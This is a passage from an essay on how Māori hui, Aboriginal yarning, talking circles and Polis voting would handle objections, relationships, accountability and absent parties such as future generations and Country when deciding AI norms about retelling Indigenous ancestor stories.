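SK's case also shows how hard it can be to recognise an objection. Holmes found that speakers in Māori meetings usually play down their own role, so a listener might have taken SK's remarks about his absence as ordinary modesty. In Stephens's reading they were more serious, and DA understood this at once. Someone who did not know the conventions could have made the opposite mistake and taken a polite remark for a resignation.

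An objection that nobody can answer may delay the decision. A traditional hui ended only in agreement, so a determined minority could prolong it considerably. Delay helps the woman if the company has agreed to wait for an answer, but if an assistant is already retelling her story, it will continue to do so during the hui.

People who still disagree can leave. Smith and colleagues quote Edward Durie as saying that hapū, or sub-tribes, "divided or fused according to the demands of the day", and a group large enough to support itself could form a new one under a suitable leader. Chiefs had to keep this in mind. Stephens cites an 1864 account by John Gorst, a colonial magistrate in the Waikato, who reported that a chief who disagreed with his people had to give way. People can also leave modern assemblies, as some delegates did when they walked out of the 2017 convention at Uluru on constitutional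 recognition of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, though a woman who leaves a hui about her own family's story is still part of the family.

### Who may speak in a hui

All this assumes that the objector can speak. In the traditional hui that Smith and colleagues describe, every free man had the right to speak. At the larger tribal gatherings, women and men who descended only from junior lines sometimes did not, depending on the tribe and the person's mana. The rule about descent may have excluded fewer men than it seems, since almost all Māori claimed chiefly rank through some family connection. Skill also mattered. Adolescent boys of chiefly families trained in oratory, and a tribe might pass over a high-born heir who spoke badly.

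An objection could also go unheard because people spoke through representatives. Leaders of extended families took their family's consensus to the hapū, and leaders of hapū took theirs to the tribe, so most people had a close relative speaking for them at large assemblies. But if the woman's family had overruled her, the assembly might hear only the family's position. She would then be in much the same situation as the thirty voters inside group B.

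Māori disagree about how old and how widespread the exclusion of women is. The Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori claims against the Crown, has heard evidence on this in its Mana Wāhine inquiry (wāhine means women). Ema Weepu told it that the women of the Waitaha people gave the formal speeches, and that the protocol began to change generations later, when another tribe arrived. Violet Walker recalled that men shuddered when women spoke, because the women got to the point. Paihere Clarke described women as matriarchs with a role equivalent to men's, except on the marae, where men spoke and women sang. These are witnesses' accounts rather than Tribunal findings, and they describe different peoples. The Spinoff's *Inside the Waitangi Tribunal's Mana Wāhine hearings* (2025) reports that the hearings covered the historical and systemic marginalisation of Māori women, so the dispute over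 who speaks is part of a larger grievance.

Other Māori reply that outsiders exaggerate the exclusion. Karaitiana Taiuru, an ethicist who works on tikanga, points out in Re: News' *Why women don't whaikōrero* that each tribe has its own protocols, and in some tribes women give the formal speeches. An NZ Herald article calls it a fallacy that women never speak on the marae, and names several who were known for doing so, such as Whaia McClutchie of Ngāti Porou and Te Puea of Tainui. It adds that at many hui, men and women can both speak freely once the formal proceedings end and the business begins.

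The last point matters for AI norms because a hui would presumably discuss a company's proposal as business. But it is only a partial answer. At the media trust, DA made his main case for keeping SK during the opening formalities, so anyone who had to wait for the business would have joined the argument late.

The right to speak may also have conditions. In Te Ao Māori News' *Long line Ngati Kahungunu wahine speaking on paepae*, a man named Ngahiwi says that his people have a long tradition of women speaking on the paepae, the place from which speakers address a gathering. He says that to speak, a woman must have high standing, know the language and tikanga, and have the support of her hapū, and that men also have to train and do their time. These conditions help ensure that speakers know what they are talking about, but they are harder to meet for a woman who wants to say that her hapū is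 wrong.

The practice is changing in some places. 1News' *Wāhine Māori given speaking rights in official pōwhiri at Waitangi* (2024) reported that a local woman would speak at each of the ten official welcomes during that year's Waitangi Day commemorations, from the porch of the meeting house, after the guests had finished their speeches. Mere Mangu had stood up during welcomes in earlier years to demand a change, despite opposition. 1News does not say that her protests caused the change, but she made them at the ceremony itself, in front of the people who could change it. A panel in RNZ's *Pae Nekeneke* (2025) discussed marae where men and women share the speaking roles.

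### Silence and pressure

Women can disagree in a hui without making a speech. In February 2025, when the Māori development minister, Tama Potaka, stood to speak at Waitangi, a group of women rose from their seats and turned their backs on him. They stood in silence, holding hands and crying, in a planned protest against the government. RNZ's *The quiet but powerful protest staged by the wāhine at Waitangi* (2025) uses the episode to argue against the idea that women lack power in the Māori world because men do more of the visible speaking.

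Everybody there could see what that silence meant, but most silences are less clear. Stephens, who knew the media trust's members well, took their nods as agreement and was probably right. In another room, a nod might mean that someone has given up or wants to go home. In a talking circle, a person who passes may be content with what others have said, or unwilling to contradict an aunt. Polis has the same problem with its "pass" votes, which in 2023 also covered "unsure". People who stayed away because they objected to the whole exercise left no votes.

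In *Can we make progress if we never question our Māori traditions*, Hautahi Kingi, an economist from Whanganui, describes more open pressure. In 2011 he won a place on a doctoral programme in the United States and needed a guarantor with enough money to support his visa application, so he asked his tribe. After a heated discussion of about three hours at a marae, which split the meeting house in two, the majority of the voting members turned him down.

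Kingi accepts that the tribe was entitled to refuse, but he objects to the grounds. According to him, his opponents took his decision to leave home for university as a sign that he had abandoned the tribe, though he had lived on his marae until he was 18. One excuse was that he had spent more time with his Pākehā mother after his parents' divorce. Over lunch he overheard the words "plastic Māori". His mother eventually mortgaged her house so that he could go to university.

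He calls this attitude *waihotanga*, roughly "leaving it alone", and says people defend it by questioning a critic's motives or whether the critic is properly Māori, or by appealing vaguely to tikanga. His other main example is the treatment of journalists at Māori Television who investigated spending by the body that runs many Māori-language preschools. Critics accused the journalists of betraying tikanga, and the lead reporter, Mihingarangi Forbes, said the team received messages telling them to leave it alone. The Māori scholar Ranginui Walker defended the journalists.

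Some readers disputed the essay. One argued that tikanga celebrates *tautohe*, or debate, and expects people to raise their complaints face to face, which lets them deal with a problem while everyone keeps their mana. The same reader thought a tribe should be wary of guaranteeing one student's visa before considering the others who might ask. Another denied that Kingi's examples were traditional and saw the influence of colonialism in them.

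Kingi is describing an argument that he lost, and the tribe might tell it differently. Even so, his account suggests that not every objection at a hui gets a patient hearing. He had three hours of discussion, part of it about whether he belonged. The rule about speaking face to face can also make it harder to disagree, because although it protects people from anonymous attacks, it suits those who are confident, fluent and secure in their position.

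Experiments on conformity suggest that the pressure to agree does not require family ties. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say aloud which of several lines matched another in length. The others in the room were working for him, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the real participant spoke. On those trials, real participants followed the group about a third of the time, although the right answer was obvious. Around a quarter of them never gave in. Conformity fell sharply when one other person gave the right answer, or when participants could write their answers privately.

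A talking circle resembles Asch's set-up in that people speak aloud, one after another. If the first five speakers all think that the assistant may retell the story, the sixth may hesitate to disagree. An objection from the second speaker would make hers easier. But Asch's students had no reasons to exchange and would not have to live with the result. People in a circle explain their views, so someone who changes her mind may have heard a good reason to.

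Researchers struggle to separate persuasion from conformity outside the laboratory. The link that Goyal and colleagues found between the balance of remarks and how opinions shifted could reflect either or both. It does suggest that a side with few speakers is at a disadvantage, however good its case is.

### Anonymity and exposure

Polis removes much of this pressure if the organisers set it up to do so. According to Small and colleagues, organisers can invite people to take part anonymously, or embed the conversation in their own website and link each participant's votes to an outside identity. They can also choose whether participants see a map of the opinion groups as they vote, which shows them where they stand relative to everyone else.

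Some objectors need anonymity. Suppose the woman's niece thinks the family guards the story too closely, and that an AI assistant should tell it to anyone who asks. On Polis she can vote that way without her family knowing. In a hui she would have to say so in front of her aunts, and Kingi's experience gives her some reason to worry about what they would say afterwards. A confidentiality rule like the one Trent University recommends for talking circles would stop people repeating her words outside the hui, but it wouldn't keep her views from her aunts.

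The woman who objects to the museum has more to lose from anonymity. Her objection is that nobody asked the family, which most voters don't know. She can say so in a separate statement on Polis, but people voting on the norm may never see it. Her vote also counts the same as anyone else's, even though the story is her family's. In the invented conversation, the norm would have fallen below the cut-off if another 38 members of group B had withheld their agreement, and some of them might have done so if they had heard her.

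How much being identified harms an objector depends on whom she is contradicting. An Elder who publicly tells an AI company that it may not use a story, with her relatives around her, may gain standing. The Elders in Barlo's study insisted on being named. The niece would be contradicting those same relatives and could lose standing. Organisers could fix the identity problem in Polis by recording which participants are Indigenous and counting their votes separately. This would have revealed the thirty objections in group B, but it would also have identified the niece if only a few people from her community took part.

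Private criticism, as in the Habermas Machine, sometimes lets people give their reasons without being identified. But that system's participants would not have to carry out a decision together. In a family of five, everyone would probably guess who had written the criticism.

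## What each method does to relationships and accountability

Relatives can be close enough to guess who wrote an anonymous comment. That closeness may make it easier or harder for them to be honest, and it affects what they can ask of one another afterwards.

### Before, during and after the talk

Relationships can make honest speech possible. The woman in Botswana who had worried about her English relaxed once Ng'andu greeted her in Setswana. Talking can also create a relationship, as when visitors at a hui become part of the tangata whenua. A relationship can make people accountable later, because someone they know may ask what they did with what they heard. Barlo, for example, had to take his analysis back to his nine Elders.

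Warm conversation, lasting relationships and accountability can each exist without the others. Strangers may speak frankly and warmly for a weekend and never meet again. A family may trust one another completely but have no way to hold the AI company that asked for their views accountable. A contract can make a company answerable to people who don't like or trust it.

Anonymous voting can allow some honesty, since even a person who trusts nobody can vote as she thinks, but it does little to create relationships. Polis can show a participant that 400 people voted much as she did, but it does not introduce her to any of them. Voters also cannot hold one another to account, because they do not know who cast which vote.

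Voters can still hold the organisers to account if the organisers publish the votes and explain how they used them. Huang and colleagues did this in 2023, so outsiders know that the cut-off for the public constitution depended on the length of Anthropic's own. But no particular person owed an answer to a participant who thought the team had merged her statement with the wrong ones.

### Thirty-six answers and twenty-two people yarning

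For *Relational Futures* (2026), Carlson and Worrell surveyed 36 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people online and held yarning circles with 22. They studied how people encounter chatbots, automated decisions and AI companions, which are programs that simulate care and intimacy. They describe the findings as initial because the project is continuing.

The Macquarie University *Relational Futures* consent form invited adults "interested in AI" to take the survey. The survey had 47 questions about their knowledge and experience of AI and took 15 to 40 minutes. Respondents could enter a draw for one of five $100 gift cards. The form stated that only the two researchers would have access to personal information and that no publication would identify anyone.

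*Been briefed* (Bledsoe, 2026), a summary of the report, says participants used AI a great deal but had mixed confidence in it, leaning towards low. The high use may partly reflect the invitation, since people with no interest in AI had little reason to answer. Participants worried about bias in health, policing and child protection, and about companies taking Indigenous knowledge. They also saw possible benefits, such as help reviving languages and easier access to services.

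Carlson and Worrell's (2026) article on their findings, *‘No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility’*, reports limited trust and, in many cases, a clear willingness to refuse to use AI. Participants thought automation could make decisions faster but also harder to see and question. They did not reject the technology outright. One feared being "left behind" and wanted Indigenous people to help design AI systems, which might otherwise reproduce existing inequalities.

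The article presents the survey and yarn findings together and does not identify which of the two its quotations come from, so it gives no evidence that the yarns brought out anything the survey missed. One participant said that AI can "miss the emotional weight or the context" of First Nations experiences. One might hope to hear such a remark in a yarn, but someone could also have typed it into a survey comment box. A fair test would ask some of the same questions in both and report the results separately.

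Samples this small cannot show how common a view is. If the 36 respondents had been a random sample, a result of 50 per cent would have had a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. They were volunteers with an interest in AI, so the true error could be larger, and nobody can calculate it. At most 58 people took part in the whole project, while Australia has hundreds of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander cultures. A small study can still raise a question that developers had not considered, and one participant may be enough to do that.

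### The AI Elder

Carlson and Worrell showed participants an AI-generated picture of an older Indigenous man in high-tech gear and asked whether an "AI Elder" could be useful, for example to help people reconnect to culture. They meant it as a provocation, to get participants to imagine AI built around care, cultural knowledge and responsibility to community instead of speed and efficiency.

Carlson and Worrell report that people responded bluntly, asking whom an AI Elder would speak for, whom it would answer to, and how it could have any real relationship to a community. The researchers conclude that people trust Elders for their relationships and accountability over time as well as their knowledge, and that an AI cannot carry obligations in this way.

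A Polis conversation might have reached the same verdict, since "An AI should not act as an Elder" could easily win support in every opinion group. But the participants' questions show why they objected, and a developer needs to know that. Making the chatbot more accurate would not resolve their objection, because it was not only about factual errors.

The University of Western Australia's *How AI has powerful uses for First Nations oral cultural knowledge* describes how the late Janet Oobagooma, a senior cultural Elder in the Kimberley, taught one of its writers Wororra words. When the writer got tongue-tied, Oobagooma would growl, "If you're gonna talk, say it properly". A chatbot could presumably correct pronunciation too, but if it taught the wrong word, nobody could take that up with the chatbot as they could with Oobagooma.

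That article is more hopeful about AI than Carlson and Worrell are. It suggests that Indigenous cultures may be natural users of generative AI because of how they have always held and passed on knowledge. The two positions are compatible if a community runs the system itself and appoints people to answer for the system's mistakes. Those people would have the obligations and would look after the software as a tool, so there would be little reason to call it an Elder.

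Macquarie University's *Relational Futures* (2026) recommends setting clear limits on AI in care and relational contexts and keeping human accountability central. As an AI norm, this could mean that an assistant asked about an ancestor story should not adopt an Elder's voice, and should tell the user who has authority to speak about the story, if it knows.

### A document with names on it

In January 2025, more than forty Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander researchers, practitioners and community members, together with allies, met at Macquarie University to discuss what AI should be like in ten years. *Envisioning Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander AI Futures Communique* (Barrowcliffe, Hutchinson et al., 2025) sets out their conclusions and lists 37 authors by name, including Carlson and Worrell.

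*Envisioning Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander AI Futures* (2025) names its authors, so readers can find out who they are and ask them about the work. Google Research lists the paper among its publications, which suggests that at least one author works there. Some readers will welcome a large AI developer's involvement and others will be suspicious of it, but both can ask about it. In an anonymous Polis conversation, a developer's employees could vote without anyone noticing.

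Individual ideas can also remain credited to the people who voiced them. The communiqué ends with the saying "What's good for mob is good for everyone" ("mob" is Aboriginal English for one's people), which it credits to L. Murray and dates two months after the meeting. When organisers of the 2023 American exercise merged three statements about racism and discrimination into one principle, nobody could be credited with it.

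The communiqué's proposals are also more specific than most Polis statements. AI systems would use Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander data only with the free, prior and informed consent of the relevant community, and only for a purpose defined beforehand. That consent would expire after a set time unless the community renewed it. A company with permission to retell an ancestor story might have to return to the community every three years, say, and explain how its assistant had used the story. A Polis result has no expiry date, although organisers can run the conversation again.

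The authors are named, which makes them answerable for the text but does not make them anyone's representatives. Barrowcliffe and colleagues do not explain how those at the meeting settled their disagreements. They acknowledge that some Indigenous Australians distrust AI and oppose using it, but the "coalition of the willing" they propose is made up of people who believe AI can and should help. The communiqué describes what governments, universities and technology companies could contribute but records no promise from any of them, so in ten years it may be hard to say who failed to do what.

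Rose Barrowcliffe, the lead author, told Ham (2025, *Report calls for AI road map*) that communities should say which problems they want AI to solve, rather than technologists "sitting in San Francisco or Sydney". The meeting took place in Sydney, but its participants included John Fejo, from an Indigenous high school in Innisfail, Far North Queensland, and Dennis Fay, who founded an enterprise that uses drones and AI to plan beach clean-ups in the Torres Strait. Barrowcliffe also planned to present the communiqué that August at an Indigenous language and technology conference in Darwin, where people who had not attended the meeting could question her in person.

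### Do people change when they meet?

Researchers have measured outcomes for participants in school talking circles and a national forum in Australia, but none of the studies tested AI norms.

The Cherokee Talking Circle is a programme to reduce substance abuse among students of the United Keetoowah Band of Cherokee Indians in Oklahoma. A counsellor and a cultural expert lead ten weekly sessions of 45 minutes, following a manual in English and Cherokee. According to 12 Wisdom Steps, students pledge to the group that they will keep what they hear confidential. Because students may see one another in class the next day, the pledge makes it safer to talk and gives the group a commitment to hold each of them to later.

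*Community partnership to affect substance abuse among Native American adolescents* compared 92 students in the talking circle programme with 87 who received standard drug education. The researchers questioned them before the sessions, immediately afterwards and 90 days later, and found significant improvements for the talking circle on every measure, including substance use and stress. The *Cherokee Talking Circle* entry in CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue of programmes, rates it "Promising" based on that study alone.

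The study was quasi-experimental and did not randomly assign individual students to a programme, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Students in the circle also had Cherokee language and culture, a cultural expert and a different way of taking turns, any of which could have helped. The result supports the programme as a whole but doesn't show how much relationships contributed.

Two later studies had the same difficulty because they also compared a complete cultural programme with standard lessons. *Preventing Substance Use Among Native American Early Adolescents* (Lowe, Liang and colleagues, 2016) tested the programme with 100 Keetoowah-Cherokee sixth graders. *Intertribal Talking Circle for the prevention of alcohol and drug use* (Lowe, Brooks and colleagues) studied 540 children aged 10 to 12 in three tribal areas and followed them for a year. This longer follow-up gives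 better evidence of whether an effect lasts.

The Australian forum is a cleaner test of meeting in person. It was a national Deliberative Poll on reconciliation between Indigenous and non-Indigenous Australians, held over three days in February 2001 at Old Parliament House in Canberra. According to Participedia, organisers recruited participants by telephone survey and deliberately included more Indigenous people than their share of the population. The 344 non-Indigenous and 46 Indigenous participants discussed topics including land rights, jobs and a government apology to the Stolen Generations, the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children whom governments had taken from their families.

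Ten of the small discussion groups had both Indigenous and non-Indigenous members, and fifteen had only non-Indigenous members. The organisers randomly assigned non-Indigenous participants to a mixed group or an all-non-Indigenous one, so any later difference between these two sets of participants should come from sharing a group with Indigenous people, not from who chose to do so.

In *Intergroup Contact in Deliberative Contexts*, Kim, Fishkin and Luskin (2018) analysed the answers of 339 non-Indigenous participants and 230 people from a similar poll in Bulgaria about the Roma. Sharing a discussion group with members of the minority increased support for policies that would benefit it. The effect was marginally stronger among people whose earlier contact with the minority had been more negative. Sharing a group seemed to work by changing how people saw the minority's disadvantages in society,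 and participants' factual knowledge about the minority did not explain the effect.

The Australian organisers credited first-hand personal stories of disadvantage with changing minds, and Kim and colleagues' result is at least consistent with that. For a norm about ancestor stories, a Polis organiser could add a page explaining what museums have done with such stories, but the woman whose family story ended up on the museum's website might change more minds in a group of fifteen than the same information would on a screen. The poll did not compare the two, however, because participants in every group received briefing materials and heard speakers.

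Across the whole poll, support for an apology rose from 46 to 70 per cent, and the share who considered reconciliation an important issue rose from 31 to 63 per cent. Groups without Indigenous members became more supportive too, and critics cited this to argue that there had been no need to over-represent Indigenous people. But everybody attended the sessions with speakers, who included the Aboriginal senator Aden Ridgeway, so the experiment measured the additional effect of having an Indigenous person in the small group.

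The poll is evidence against the idea that talking helps only when people already have a long relationship. Kim and colleagues note that participants in such events don't know one another beforehand and are unlikely to become long-term friends, yet a weekend was enough to change opinions. Since they analysed only the majority's answers, their results do not show what the Indigenous participants gained from explaining their disadvantages to strangers.

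The weekend did less for accountability. Philip Ruddock, a government minister, said that the government had not apologised because it did not feel personally to blame for what earlier governments had done. An Aboriginal man asked, "Why won't the government face their demons?" The exchange became heated, and the moderator silenced the man for speaking out of turn. A talking circle would also have made him wait his turn, but the minister would then have had to listen until he finished. Neither format could have made the minister act on what he heard.

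Kimberly Cook, a researcher who observed the poll, saw acceptance grow over the weekend, but she and a co-author warned that "warm glows" could hinder structural change as easily as help it. A later prime minister apologised in 2008. According to Participedia, the poll's effect on policy is hard to gauge, and there is a lack of research on whether it had a lasting effect on participants.

Studies of other forums suggest that some effects can last. Knobloch and Gastil's *Civic (Re)socialisation* examined surveys from the 2009 Australian Citizens' Parliament and a 2010 citizens' panel in Oregon. Participants reported more engagement in their communities, but rarely any increase in formal political participation. *Citizen participation in a deliberative poll* examined a 2002 Australian poll on a bill of rights and found that people who felt fairly treated or who identified as participants in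 the poll tended to become more politically engaged. Neither predicted whether they changed their minds. How people treat one another at a meeting may therefore matter even when it doesn't affect the result, though the finding is a correlation.

### Interviews that borrow the name

One objection to relying on yarning is that anybody can use the word. A company could invite six Aboriginal people to a meeting room, ask them prepared questions for an hour, and call it a yarn. *Storying Ways to Reflect on Power, Contestation, and Yarning Research Method Application* (2022) makes a related criticism of university research through an imagined interview with a character called Settler-Colonisation. It argues that academic institutions favour non-Indigenous ways of knowing, and that researchers who use yarning can fail to recognise how much Indigenous knowledge it contains.

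*Yarning as an Interview Method for Non-Indigenous Clinicians and Health Researchers* (Byrne, McLellan and colleagues, 2021) uses three yarns to examine how far non-Indigenous people may rightfully use and adapt the method. Developers would face the same question, since many of the staff they sent would presumably not be Indigenous.

The criticism is that a real practice is being misused. Barlo and colleagues' protocols offer some ways to tell the practice from its misuse. An outsider can ask whether the speakers could change the subject, whether they decided how long to talk, and whether they could correct or withdraw their words after seeing the analysis. If the answer to all three is no, the company has held an interview. There is nothing wrong with an interview, but the company shouldn't claim the relationships a yarn would have created.

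Some surveys are also more accountable than their format suggests. *Gari Yala 2* (2026), an Indigenous-led report from the University of Technology Sydney on Indigenous people's experiences at work, credits its 2020 predecessor with lasting changes. Some employers began to pay Indigenous staff for "cultural load", the extra work that colleagues expect of them on Indigenous matters, and others made new Indigenous appointments. This is the project's own assessment, and employers may have had other reasons, but it suggests that a survey can have consequences when the people who ran it follow up on the results.

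### Who keeps the recording

Even after a well-run yarn, researchers may control the record of what people said. The Relational Futures survey data went to Macquarie University's online storage. That protects respondents' privacy, and the project was Indigenous-led, but it recommends community governance of data in all AI systems. Privacy and community governance can conflict, because people in a community that controlled the full transcripts of a yarn might be able to work out which of their neighbours had said what.

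The danger is greater when an AI company makes the recording. A yarn about whether an assistant may retell an ancestor story is likely to include the story. A company that trains language models would then hold another digital copy, perhaps a better one than the museum's. Barrowcliffe and colleagues warn that AI models are already scraping Indigenous data from galleries, libraries, archives and museums. Anonymous votes on a short statement carry much less of this risk.

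Indigenous data sovereignty offers an answer, although it demands a lot from the organisers. *Indigenous Data Sovereignty and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* includes the right to interpret data, so giving a community a copy of the recording would not be enough if the company still decided what the speakers had meant.

At a conference covered in BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI*, Diné/Navajo geneticist Krystal Tsosie described health research in which community members would set the research questions, the data would stay on ancestral lands, and the design would aim to benefit the community from the start. In a discussion of AI norms, the family might likewise decide that the real question was how the museum got the story, and keep the only recording.

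Some communities are working on storing their data themselves. Te Ao Māori News' *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* reports on Māori technologist Amber Craig, who has traced how whānau, or extended families, in Wairarapa are regaining control of their data. People at Papawai Marae are considering how to recover data that others have taken about their land and water, and how to host it on their own land. Craig fears that technology companies will otherwise sell Māori knowledge and whakapapa back to Māori.

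When a community keeps a recording, the company has to ask each time it wants to listen, which gives the community practical leverage. But this also makes it harder for outsiders to check the company's account of what people said. The family could approve a short statement for release while the story itself stays on the marae.

### People whom nobody in the room knows

Close relationships can also exclude people. Bessarab's host worked out who she was when he found that he knew her cousin. A visitor with no such connection might have had a harder time. Kingi had grown up on his marae, but his tribe argued about whether he still belonged.

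Government policy cut some of these connections. According to Participedia, a 1997 inquiry found that authorities had forcibly removed at least one in ten Indigenous children from their families between 1910 and 1970. The daughter of someone they removed may not know which relatives to name when a yarn begins. She may also be the kind of person who asks a chatbot about her ancestors, and Carlson and Worrell suggested using their AI Elder to reconnect with culture. Rejecting the AI Elder doesn't meet her need, and a process that begins with family connections could exclude her from deciding what the chatbot tells her.

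Circle methods have ways of bringing in strangers, such as the pōwhiri and unhurried social yarning, and whanaungatanga does not always require shared ancestors. But all of this depends on someone inviting the newcomer and on the newcomer being willing to come.

Polis doesn't require an introduction, so she could take part on the first day and write, "The AI should help people find their families." If others supported the statement, the organisers would learn of the need, but they would still have to find someone in the community willing to meet her.

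## How absent people, future generations and Country are heard

The daughter of someone the authorities removed can write a statement on Polis if she hears about the conversation before it closes. If she doesn't, others will decide without her whether an AI assistant may retell her ancestors' story. Her unborn grandchildren and her ancestors cannot take part, and if the story is about a spring, the spring cannot take part either.

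### Three kinds of absence

Some absent parties are living people whom nobody consulted. They may not have heard about the consultation, or the organisers may have screened them out, as happened in 2023 to Americans who had not been talking about AI. A relative can speak for them, with good authority if they asked her to. They can also correct her, for example by saying they never gave the support she claimed for them.

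Surveys often account for people they didn't reach by weighting the answers of those they did. If young men make up 10 per cent of a population but only 5 per cent of the respondents, researchers can count each young man's answers twice. This assumes that the young men who answered think like those who didn't, and it cannot represent a community with no members in the sample.

Nobody can consult the dead or the unborn. The dead may have left instructions, such as that only certain relatives should repeat a story, and if someone misreports them, others who heard them can object. People claim to speak for the unborn as parents, relatives or officials, but the unborn have left no instructions and can dispute what was said only later, when they are living with the result.

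Animals, rivers and places exist now, but people disagree about whether they can take part in a discussion. Someone may speak for a spring because they have customary authority, as mana whenua do, or scientific knowledge. If they predict that more visitors won't harm the spring and its banks then wear away, anyone can see that they were wrong, but a claim about what the spring wants is much harder to correct.

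### Greeting the dead and the land

Speakers at a hui open by greeting the land and the dead as well as the people present. Everyone therefore hears who else has an interest in the matter before the speaker begins to argue.

The land is also a relative. Smith and colleagues retell a narrative in which Ranginui, the Sky father, and Papatūānuku, the Earth mother, embraced so tightly that their children lived in the dark between them. The children held a hui about how to separate them, and Tane, the god of the forests, pushed them apart. The parents wept for each other but were not angry. Smith and colleagues treat this hui as a precedent for settling difficulties through open discussion. In their telling, though, the children talk among themselves, so this first hui decided to separate the parents without giving them a say.

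Whakapapa makes descendants a party to the matter. The word literally means to place in layers, and Stephens cites David Jones, who compares whakapapa to the mat people weave for the birth of a chiefly child. A child born into the family of the ancestor story would likewise have connections to it from birth. Because such connections carry entitlements, her claim to the story would not depend on her living relatives' generosity.

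Later generations can also reopen decisions. Hirini Moko Mead, a scholar of tikanga whom Stephens quotes, says that more than one generation usually validates tikanga procedures. The descendants could therefore change a decision about an AI assistant, as three Te Arawa tribes in 1975 changed the rule about arriving at funerals. But by then the assistant might have told the story to many people.

Living people still choose which connections to mention. Stephens writes that people may emphasise some and play down others, and that politics affects which ones they keep up. SK had also known the dead leader DA invoked at the media trust, and could have objected if DA had misrepresented him. People know an ancestor who died two centuries ago only through what others have passed down.

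It is also uncertain how much remembering earlier generations changes what people decide. PsyPost's *Reflecting on past generations' sacrifices doesn't appear to make people more willing* describes studies in which participants who thought about past generations' sacrifices felt more obligation to future generations than those who thought about past fashions. But the researchers found no convincing evidence that thinking about sacrifices made participants more willing to pay a higher tax to help future generations cope with climate change. Private reflection is very different from hearing a relative greet your dead grandfather in front of the family, so the result may not apply to hui. It is still a reason not to assume that acknowledging the ancestors protects their interests.

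### Yarning with Country

Some accounts of yarning treat Country as a participant that people can listen to. In *Yarning with Country*, Hughes and Barlo present their work as a conversation "between people and with Country", because they say this kind of sharing happens in person and in place, between beings. They argue that people would benefit from a more communicative relationship with Country, which would require them to get better at listening, respecting, sharing and letting be. Stuart Barlo, a Yuin man, is the researcher who yarned with the nine Elders.

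The Bawaka collective applies a similar idea to authorship. Four Yolŋu sisters, Elders and caretakers of the Bawaka homeland in northern Australia, work with a daughter and four non-Indigenous academics and publish with them as Bawaka Country. The name covers the land, sky, animals, plants and songs as well as the people. According to the collective, all of these communicate and shape how people think and act, so its members may sit on the beach and pay attention to *bäru*, the crocodile. In *Working with and learning from Country* (2015), the collective questions human "author-ity" and asks researchers to consider what it means to live as part of the world rather than separate from it.

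If the family yarned beside the spring, they might spend some of the time watching and listening, and they might notice that the path had widened since the museum put the story online. They might also ask whether anybody should tell the story away from the spring, which a company that had come to discuss the wording of a retelling would probably not have thought to ask. "Letting be" adds the option of leaving the story alone for now.

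A person still has to put into words what Country has communicated. Two relatives could sit at the same spring and leave with opposite answers, so even people who agree that Country speaks need to know whose account to rely on. At Bawaka, the sisters have a recognised responsibility as caretakers. An AI company has no such standing, and it could not check a spokesperson's account by visiting the spring.

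A sceptic would say that the spokesperson is attributing her own opinion to a place, and the Bawaka collective would reject that description. A company can act sensibly without settling the argument. It can find out which people are responsible for the spring, ask more than one of them, and be wary if the only person who says that Country approves would also receive the licence fee.

### No row in the matrix

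Polis fills in a participant's missing votes with averages, but it has no row of votes to complete for an absent party. Future generations and places such as a spring enter the conversation only if somebody writes a statement about them, and living people then vote on that statement.

The easiest remedy is for organisers to write such statements themselves and seed the conversation with them. Most people would probably agree that "The AI should consider people who are not yet born", since they give up nothing by agreeing. "The AI should not reveal where a traditional story took place, even if users ask" would protect the spring more, but the people voting would no longer be able to get that information from the AI. The objection to seeding is that organisers have to guess what an absent party's interest is, and living people still decide whether it counts.

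Organisers could also reserve proxy votes, by giving some participants an extra vote to cast for an absent party. They would have to decide how much these votes should matter. The invented norm "An AI assistant may retell any story that someone has published" scored 0.81 in a conversation with 1,000 voters. Suppose five people each cast an extra vote against it for the unborn. If those votes fall in the smaller opinion group, the score barely moves:

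541/602 × 361/407 = about 0.80

If the organisers count the five as a group of their own, it collapses:

541/602 × 361/402 × 1/7 = about 0.12

The same five votes could have almost no effect or come close to a veto, and nobody can ask future generations which would be fair.

Proxies may also use the extra vote for themselves. *Proxy Voting for Future Generations* (2023) tested this with 54 visitors to a Japanese university festival, in groups of three. Two members of each group voted on how to share money with the third, who stood for a future generation and had no vote. They could take 1,400 yen each and leave 600 for the third member, give everybody 1,000, or take 600 each and leave 1,400. When one of the two received a second vote to cast on the third member's behalf, 5 of the 18 proxies used it for the option that paid the third member least. All five had chosen the same option for themselves.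 The share of votes for the other two options rose only from 47 to 52 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Giving some people an extra vote may also affect how the others vote. In *Voting on Behalf of a Future Generation* (2019), a laboratory experiment with students, voters became less likely to choose an equal split if someone else in the group had two votes for no stated reason. The drop disappeared when the experimenters explained that the second vote was for a future generation. Organisers who reserve proxy votes should therefore tell everybody what those votes are for.

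Even parents may not make better proxies. *Proxy Voting for Future Generations* summarises an online experiment in which 2,000 parents proposed donations to non-profits working for a better future, and everyone then gave the median amount. The donation was smaller when parents of under-age children could make a second proposal on their children's behalf. Kamijo, an economist who worked on several of these studies, reports that mothers were generous towards future generations under ordinary voting but less so under proxy voting. Perhaps some felt that the second proposal took care of their children, so they could think of themselves in the first.

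A third remedy would be to have a language model vote as, for example, a descendant living in 2100. Small and colleagues describe how Polis already uses an imaginary participant to estimate how far a statement separates people. It calculates where someone who had agreed with that statement and voted on nothing else would appear on the map. This calculation affects only which statements people see, whereas simulated voters would change the result.

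If a model simulated living people whom nobody had reached, organisers could later find some of them and compare their votes with the model's. They could not check simulated votes from the unborn this way, and the model would be extrapolating from what people have written so far. Simulated voters are also easy to produce in large numbers and might vote very much alike, so Polis could well put them in their own opinion group. Thirty simulated descendants might then be able to block a norm, a power that thirty real Indigenous voters would lack if they were scattered within a larger group.

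### A student who spoke for the next group

Giving future generations a spokesperson in a discussion had a larger effect than proxy votes did. Kamijo and three co-authors tested this with 180 students at Kochi University of Technology in 2014 and published the results in 2017. They divided the students into 60 groups of three and arranged the groups in 12 sequences of five. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and agree how to split the chosen sum.

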